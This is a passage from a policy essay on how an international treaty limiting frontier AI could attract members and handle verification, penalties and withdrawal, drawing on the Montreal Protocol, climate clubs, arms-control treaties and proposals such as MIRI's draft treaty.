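The members also considered banning products that outsiders had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that such a ban wasn't feasible, according to UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them.

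Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled substances per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. This wasn't enough for China and India, which argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for substitutes. In June 1990 the members created a fund for this, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This was a very small sum to bring in two countries whose growing demand for refrigerators could have undone everyone else's cuts.

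In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. By 2009 every state had ratified the protocol. Consumption of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

Two features of the protocol's text made it easier to tighten. Members can vote for faster cuts in a substance the protocol already covers, and the vote binds all members without further ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By 2014 every state had ratified the first four amendments.

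In the ten-state model, tightening a modest treaty drives members out. The Montreal Protocol did not lose members as its duties grew, and the trade ban is a plausible explanation, since a country that left would lose more trade as membership grew. It also helped that chemical companies developed substitutes fairly quickly, and that American government studies found the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. The trade ban and the fund began within a few years of each other, so nobody can say how much either achieved by itself.

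The Kigali Amendment of 2016 gives some indication of how states act when they face no immediate penalty for staying out. It limits hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer, and its ban on trade with outsiders begins only in 2033. It took effect in 2019 with 65 ratifications. About 50 countries had still not ratified when the WTO wrote its account, and some have since joined. Most states therefore joined more than a decade before staying out would restrict their trade. They may have been preparing for the ban, or they may have had other sufficient reasons to join.

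The members also had to decide what counted as staying out. A 1992 amendment limited the use of certain CFC substitutes, and a 1999 amendment limited their production. Some states accepted the first but not the second. A document that UNEP published for the members' fifteenth meeting argued that treating such a state exactly like one that had accepted neither would be unfair and would remove the additional incentive to accept the first amendment. An AI treaty with several protocols would have the same problem if a state got no chips until it ratified all of them, because it would have little reason to ratify the easy ones first.

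### A climate club on paper

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested how large a penalty a strict climate treaty would need. Members of his hypothetical club set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. The model divides the world into 15 regions, and each region joins if doing so makes it richer.

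His first example has a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a tariff of 4%. All the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Effect on the United States | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | +36.7 | −15.6 |
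| Total | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariffs, the United States would be better off outside by $8.2 billion, which is C − S in the condition for joining. The tariffs bring it $36.7 billion if it joins and cost it $15.6 billion if it stays out, so with them it is $44.1 billion better off joining.

Nordhaus then tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero.

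| Carbon price | How many of the 15 regions joined |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | All or most, even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | Nine at a 1% tariff, all 15 once it reached 2% or 3% |
| $50 | About three at 2%, but 13 at 6% |
| $100 | About four at 9%, and never all 15, even at 10% |

The cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff costs an outsider the same amount regardless, so above a certain carbon price most regions would rather pay the tariff. At middling tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target because so few regions joined. Penalties therefore allow a treaty to set stricter standards and keep a large membership, but only up to a limit, beyond which stricter standards can achieve less than weaker ones.

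The model makes generous assumptions, including that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments have already changed trade law to allow the tariffs. Retaliation matters most when a club is small, and the economists Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider argued in a 2022 article that small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions. Nordhaus presents his club as an extended example, not a proposal, and warns that it could damage the world trading system.

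The tariffs in the model also raise money for the countries that charge them, which gives members a reason to carry out the threat. Refusing to sell AI chips, by contrast, loses the exporter a sale. Chipmakers would press their governments for exceptions, and a country outside the treaty could encourage this by offering large orders.

Nordhaus also left out catastrophic thresholds. He notes that if emissions above some level would cause unlimited damage, many different groups of countries could keep the world below it, and membership might be unstable, with several countries joining or leaving together. A drafter therefore can't use his tariff rates to work out how large a penalty an AI treaty would need.

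### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects military sites and private factories to inspection. It also restricts members' chemical trade with countries that haven't joined, with tighter limits on more dangerous chemicals.

| Type of chemical | Example | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons agents and closely related chemicals | Sarin | Banned from the start |
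| Ingredients with limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| Chemicals that industry uses in large amounts | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Exporters need a promise from the buyer's government about its use |

These limits helped to win over the United States. Its chemical industry lobbied for the convention, even though companies would have to admit inspectors if the Senate approved it. An industry association estimated that companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. That was only about 1% of American chemical exports, and the association had reason to choose a high figure. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. A fairly small penalty for staying out may be enough to persuade a country to join if it falls on companies that would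 otherwise oppose the treaty.

The convention had 87 members when it took effect and has 193 today, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out, and limits on trade in ink ingredients were never likely to change their security policies. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening to attack it for gassing civilians, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. The trade limits attracted governments that had little use for chemical weapons. The convention is still valuable without the countries that stayed out, because chemical weapons in one country don't put the whole world in danger. Dangerous AI in one country might, so an AI treaty with similar gaps might not be valuable.

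The Basel Convention on hazardous waste shows how an exemption can weaken the penalty for staying out of a treaty. It bans members from trading waste with non-members, except under separate agreements with suitable standards. The United States has such agreements and has never ratified the convention.

### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international organisation that would check whether each country regulated its AI developers properly. It would certify countries rather than companies, so it wouldn't need to inspect every laboratory itself. Participating countries would refuse imports of AI products from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

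The idea comes partly from aviation and shipping, where international bodies audit how well governments enforce safety rules. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It has no treaty and imposes no fines, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks become more careful about dealing with them. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

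The proposal's import ban could also cover goods made with the help of uncertified AI. That would run into the Montreal Protocol's problem with circuit boards, because nobody at a port can tell which AI system helped design a car. A ban on chips and on AI services sold directly to customers would be much easier to enforce.

The proposal covered only civilian AI, and governments have not created the organisation. The closest equivalent was a US rule from January 2025 that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. Its conditions mostly concerned security and keeping chips away from China, not the safety of the AI systems trained on them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

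### A halt with chips for members

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use control of chips to support a much stricter treaty. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from a new international agency.

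Members would have to put their AI chips in facilities that the agency monitors. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running constantly at maximum speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and real training is slower. The two limits therefore fit together fairly well, though the gap between them would shrink as algorithms improved.

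Only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. MIRI's technical governance team has written a later version of the agreement, and MIRI describes its other incentives and penalties. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help. Outsiders would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban outsiders' AI services, partly to keep less careful foreign companies from undercutting domestic ones.

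These incentives would work well on some countries. A Gulf state that hosts data centres but has no frontier developer, for example, would give up little by joining. If it refused, it would keep the chips it already had, but chips wear out and become obsolete, so its losses from staying out would grow each year.

These incentives would do almost nothing to attract the United States and China. They would provide most of the computing power that the treaty shares out, so access to it would be no reward, and they would lose the most by stopping. They would join only if they valued the added safety enough. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and a government that agreed would give up almost anything to prevent it. But the draft would not compensate a government that thought the danger remote for what it gave up.

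The agency's council would have 15 members, with permanent seats for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would take most decisions by simple majority, and the draft gives nobody a veto. That avoids the paralysis of the World Trade Organization, but two countries could be outvoted on rules that apply mainly to them.

MIRI accepts that a single reckless project outside the treaty could make everyone else's restraint pointless, but argues that a coalition in control of chips could make such a project very difficult, and could detect and stop it if necessary. MIRI would have the coalition respond to a country moving towards superintelligence with sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware. At that point the treaty would depend on the members' willingness to attack rather than on making membership attractive.

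### Market access as leverage

Middle powers have less control over chips, but they have many customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Project Syndicate essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. They suggest that countries such as Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to developers that test their models before release and submit to independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and could prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

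Joint action has some political support. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier models. The group included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United Kingdom. Its statement is only a call to action and doesn't commit any member to closing a market.

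The market-access plan puts pressure on companies, which may be easier to influence than governments. OpenAI, for example, made changes within about four weeks of Italy's 2023 order against it. Testing and audits cost far less than losing Europe, India and Japan as customers, so developers would probably accept them if the countries stayed united. But the same penalty may be far too small to enforce a halt to frontier training, which would cost developers much more. In Nordhaus's model, too, a penalty that enforces a cheap standard can fail to enforce an expensive one.

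The plan also has gaps that a higher penalty wouldn't close. Like the EU's declaration on companies, it might not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Developers that publish their models for free have no sales to lose, and people in the coalition's countries could download the models anyway. For a similar reason, Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of goods. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

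Retaliation is a more immediate danger. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. ECFR's *Capability club* adds that the United States used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A large coalition would be harder to intimidate than one country, but the United States could offer each member a separate deal.

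Some experts think the middle powers need to become stronger first. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an unnamed policy adviser said at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, because "we don't have the right chips right now." Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a modest joint effort that would preserve some choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that safety advocates in these countries should turn from global governance to national interests. These approaches could increase a coalition's leverage later, but frontier developers would be free to carry on in the meantime.

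### Pax Silica

An AI club called Pax Silica already exists. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. It was designed to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, rather than to make AI safer.

On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed alongside the six countries already named. They declared that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor" and agreed to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience.

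The declaration doesn't limit training or require model testing. It focuses on the risk that hostile actors might steal technology or cut off supplies. It doesn't specify what a member would lose by ignoring it, and it requires very little, which may be one reason ten governments could sign it less than a year after the launch.

Pax Silica could still help someone drafting a safety treaty. Its members include countries that want American chips for large data centres, and the United States could supply those chips only to countries that report large training runs or admit inspectors. However, the ten did not include some important suppliers, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. According to Anews, the Financial Times reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

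The American government would also have to want this. One working group is meant to develop "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. China is an even greater problem, because the declaration describes its signatories as "aligned partners", which makes it an unlikely basis for a treaty that China must join.

### How a club could fail

A country shut out of one club has a reason to start another, whatever the first club's purpose, and China already has AI partnerships with 28 countries. The State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025). When reporters asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported.

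A rival bloc weakens a club's penalties even for countries that don't much like the rival. Suppose a state would gain 8 by free riding but lose 12 without American chips, so it joins the American club. If China then offers it chips and models worth 7, it would lose only 5 by staying out, which is less than the 8 it would gain, so it no longer joins. The two blocs might also compete for members by relaxing their safety rules.

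The best protection against a rival club is to have the United States and China in the same one, since no other country could build a comparable alternative. Their current talks are far from that. If they did agree, they could bring in most other countries quickly, because nearly every country with many advanced chips depends on one or both of them. A club is therefore better for expanding an agreement between the two countries than for producing one.

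Denying chips to a country that can make them achieves little. China already makes some of its own, and export controls may push it to make more. MIRI replies that every stage of the supply chain is extremely hard to copy. It claims that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the best AI hardware, but only if the coalition includes China, the United States and close US allies.

MIRI also points to the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world can treat countries that defy a treaty. North Korea is a poor example because it built nuclear weapons even though sanctions made it much poorer. In the notes to the draft treaty, MIRI acknowledges that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world has survived these four failures, but MIRI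 believes it could not survive one superintelligence. Threatening to destroy a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the kind of war that the treaty's members hoped to avoid.

Countries outside a club may suspect that its founders are using safety as an excuse to hold others back and keep their own lead. The suspicion is reasonable if the founders keep training frontier systems while denying chips to everyone else. Drafters can address it by putting the heaviest duties on the founders, as the Montreal Protocol did when rich countries cut their CFCs first and paid for others to follow. MIRI's draft does the same, because American and Chinese developers would have to stop training frontier systems first.

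If existing members can reject an applicant for political reasons, the club will look like an alliance whatever its safety rules are. A better treaty would list the conditions for joining and admit any country that met them. It could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption and lift the penalties for any non-member that followed the rules and let inspectors confirm it. That would let China comply without joining an American-led organisation, and Taiwan could take part in the same way.

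## Set the terms for verification, penalties and withdrawal

An exemption for outsiders who follow the rules is safe only if inspectors can tell who is following them. The articles on verification, penalties and withdrawal help determine how strict a treaty is in practice, because a duty that nobody can check does little to constrain a government willing to cheat. They also affect who joins. A government might accept a limit on training but refuse to let foreigners into its laboratories, or refuse a treaty it can't leave.

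### Joining and obeying

A state can join a treaty and obey it, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. Let V be what membership is worth to the state, including any trade penalties it avoids, and let C be the cost of obeying. A cheat saves C and gains a further G, such as a lead over its rivals, but spends H on hiding what it does. The treaty's penalty is F. A cheat suffers it with probability p, and an honest member with probability q, because inspectors make mistakes. If staying out is worth zero, the other two payoffs are:

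Join and obey: V − C − qF

Join and cheat: V + G − H − pF

A government does better by obeying the treaty than by cheating if (p − q)F > G + C − H, so the penalty F must be large enough to deter cheating. It does better by obeying than by staying out if V − C > qF, so the penalty must also be small enough that the risk of being penalized by mistake doesn't keep honest governments from joining.

The numbers in the table are invented. V is 10, C is 4, G is 5 and H is 1.

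| Inspections | Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest state | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest state will risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 5% | 22.9 | 120 |
| Better detection | 80% | 5% | 10.7 | 120 |
| Fewer false accusations | 40% | 1% | 20.5 | 600 |
| Poor detection | 10% | 5% | 160 | 120 |
| Many false accusations | 40% | 20% | 40 | 30 |

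In the starting case, raising the penalty from 30 to 100 makes cheating much less attractive, but it also cuts an honest member's gain from 4.5 to 1. Better detection lets drafters use a smaller penalty without making membership less attractive. Fewer false accusations make honest states more willing to join and increase the advantage of obeying over cheating. With poor detection or many false accusations, no penalty can both deter cheating and keep membership attractive to honest states.

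A treaty with poor detection can still attract many members. If the penalty is 20 and inspectors catch only 10% of violations, a member that complies gains 5 and one that cheats gains 12. A state would then join and cheat, and the treaty would have as many members as if that state had complied.

The model leaves out the risk that inspections will expose a state's secrets. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, calls this the "security-transparency tradeoff" and notes that it has undercut past arms control agreements. Suppose the better inspections in the table would expose secrets worth 3 to the state. Honest members and cheats both lose these secrets, so the smallest useful penalty is still 10.7. But the largest penalty an honest state will risk falls from 120 to 60, and if the secrets are worth 6 or more, the state won't join.

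### Biological weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons since 1975, has very broad membership but almost no means of detecting violations. It has 189 parties (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*) and no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

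The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and secretly expanded its weapons programme. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

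Without inspections, it was also hard for members that complied to prove it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were still making them until he visited their sites in 1991. Negotiators drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets and still miss a determined cheat.

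The United States and the Soviet Union were the only two parties to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty when they signed it in 1987. They agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited bases at short notice. Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories around the clock. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled part of a banned one, so the Americans used X-ray equipment to tell the two missiles apart.

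The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. American officials say that Russia began testing a banned missile around 2008, which Russia denies. The United States gave six months' notice and left in August 2019. President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. The treaty worked very well while inspections lasted, then failed partly because Russia was suspected of cheating and partly because China was not a member.

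Inspections might not have made the Biological Weapons Convention effective. A laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much of the same equipment, whereas missiles are large and have few other uses. The convention may have so many members partly because its drafters didn't attempt such difficult inspections. Drafters of an AI treaty need to know which parts of AI development are easy to inspect, as missiles are, and which are hard to inspect because the same equipment has both permitted and prohibited uses.

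### What inspectors could check in 2026

Large data centres are the most like missiles, in that satellites can detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that satellites can reliably detect sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Sites of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres missed only four sites, all below 10 megawatts.

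The table compares how visible a cluster is with how long it would take to exceed two possible limits. The times assume each chip runs at 40% of a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| H100 chips | What an outside observer would see | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is hard to conceal | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, usually detectable | 10 months | 3 days |
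| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 79 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP is therefore much easier to police than the 10^24 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Breaking the higher limit within a year would require a site that satellites can usually see, while a site that looks like an ordinary commercial building would be enough to break the lower one in that time. At the eight-month halving rate, a treaty that starts at 10^26 would have to lower its limit to 10^24 in less than four and a half years, and would then be far harder to enforce.

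These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger number would be difficult. They cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

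Inspectors could also make false accusations, because a steady 10-megawatt load might come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI cluster. The United States alone has well over a hundred cryptocurrency mines. Electricity records are therefore a good reason to visit a site but a poor basis for punishing a state.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible to track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They didn't assess whether companies and governments would agree to this.

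Inspectors at a known data centre must also find out what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on technology: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but they work only if someone involved reveals the cheating or lies about it unconvincingly.

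A complete halt to training is easier to verify than a rule that allows some training and forbids the rest, because inspectors can, as a last resort, have a data centre switched off and check that it stays off. But states would give up far more under a halt, so they may be less willing to join a treaty that requires one.

Inspectors can't yet measure how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Researchers have no comparable way to tell in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Their methods for studying what happens inside these systems don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed under a compute threshold without knowing whether the resulting model is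 safe.

Research ideas are the most like microbes, since an algorithm that halves the computation a developer needs can fit in an email. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check limits on such research. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the field, both of which should help inspectors. It also predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to interview.

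*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to reduce the need for inspections. States would deploy AI agents that follow orders but refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. This might reassure other governments about how a state uses its agents. But someone would still have to check that the state wasn't also running agents without this restriction, and the article treats technical feasibility as an open question.

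### National regulators

Many proposals leave everyday enforcement to national regulators. Critics object that a regulator might not act against its own government's wishes. If a government secretly decides to build a forbidden system, its regulator will probably face pressure to approve the paperwork or ignore the violation.

The objection is especially strong for China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials have their own reasons to protect local companies. In the 2010s, some local governments under-reported pollution and tampered with air-quality monitors to protect industry. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Beijing could do the same for AI if it wanted the treaty to work, but its inspections wouldn't help if Beijing itself wanted to cheat.

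American regulators aren't fully independent either. The US AI Safety Institute belonged to the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An institute that depends on a minister for its budget and leadership would find it hard to declare the country's best model too dangerous to finish.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A later version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), at least addresses the problem. The treaty's technical body would support independent checks by both governments. The draft also includes a promise, taken from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty,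 not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote monitoring.

Foreign inspectors could also verify compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects some civilian nuclear sites in China, but only those China has offered. An AI treaty would need inspectors who could choose which sites to visit, including military ones, and this may be the hardest term for either government to accept.

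### What the first state to cheat would gain

A fine would do little to deter a government that expected cheating to give it lasting dominance. In a treaty between the United States and China, the main penalty for a violation would be that the other side also stopped complying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that a treaty is most stable when the first state to break it gains the least.

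In their model, the treaty is worth 1 to each of two rivals. If either breaks it, both race to build advanced AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the state that broke the treaty first wins with probability w. Winning is worth W, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the treaty doesn't pay if:

W × (1 − d) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should keep to the treaty unless it thinks cheating first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If the other side notices at once, the first to cheat may have little more than an even chance of winning. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a short head start could be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

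Assuming that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe makes the treaty look more stable than it probably is, because most governments would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.5, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74% to 61%.

The same reasoning applies to joining. A leading state that expects to win the race with 80% probability, and values winning at 1.5, would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The trailing state could also offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader.

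Aarne and Petrie study security hardware that could either report how AI chips are used or block forbidden uses automatically. They think reporting would probably make a treaty more stable, even though blocking sounds stricter. If one state found a way around the blocks, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheating state could build a long lead. With reporting alone, the rival could respond as soon as it detected the violation. But both sides would keep plenty of unrestricted computing power, so the race could restart very quickly if the treaty collapsed.

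### A pause that depends on test results

A treaty can also postpone its most demanding obligation until evidence shows it is needed. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of every model above a compute threshold, including military ones. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause work on the model.

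This clause could attract governments that doubt the danger, because they should also think a pause unlikely and so have less reason to object. Suppose a state would lose 30 units from a pause, but its government sees only a 10% chance that the institutes will ever call for one. Its expected loss from the clause when it decides whether to join is then 3 units.

When the institutes do call for a pause, however, the state faces the full loss from obeying. With the other invented numbers from the starting case, a penalty of 20 is enough to deter cheating if the state loses 3 by obeying, but the penalty must be at least 97 if it loses 30. If drafters base the penalty on the loss that states expect when they sign, it will be much too small once a pause is called.

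The proposal also leaves unclear what happens if the tests are inconclusive. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. Many frontier models could meet neither condition. The UK's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe, so stopping training until the institute is convinced could halt nearly all of it. If training can continue until someone proves danger, the treaty might never stop any. Drafters will have to choose between these rules, and the first, much stricter one is much more likely to keep governments out.

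The treaty relies on states to enforce a pause on their own developers, which raises the problem of national regulators again. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. If experts from several countries also had to judge the test results together, a government would find it harder to hide a bad one.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Governments are more willing to accept a strict duty if they can escape it when circumstances change. Suppose a government thinks a treaty has an 80% chance of bringing it a gain of 3 and a 20% chance of costing it 20, perhaps because an outsider races ahead. On average it would lose 1.6, so it stays out. If it could leave in time to limit the loss to 5, it would gain 1.4 on average and would join. (These numbers are invented too.)

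Finke recommends that an agreement to limit training computation last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Unlike the ozone convention, this plan would impose the limit from the start and postpone only the decision on when to relax it.

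A fixed end date favours whichever state most wants to resume training, because it only has to refuse an extension. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit during the term.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind an outsider that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. About 28% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010 have a notice period of four months or less. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the ABM Treaty required six, and the nuclear ban treaty requires twelve.

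Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He points to disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. In 2002 the United States used the "extraordinary events" clause to leave the ABM Treaty so it could build missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

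A frontier AI treaty that is easy to leave could fail just when states need it. A breakthrough that made AI much more dangerous would probably also make a lead in AI much more valuable, and a government could call the breakthrough an extraordinary event to justify withdrawing. If the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to stay.

But omitting the withdrawal clause wouldn't stop a great power that had decided to leave. It might cheat instead, and the other members would get no warning. A notice period is most useful as a warning, provided that the limits and inspections continue until its last day. With four months of inspected notice, the other side would know that a race might be coming, and both governments would have some time to negotiate before it began.

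Drafters can also limit the grounds for leaving. They could allow withdrawal only if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the training limit or that another member has broken it, and require an emergency meeting of members before any state leaves. A government could still ignore these conditions, but it would have to do so openly. This clause would reassure a state that fears being the only one to obey, but it would offer less to one that merely wants to keep its options open.
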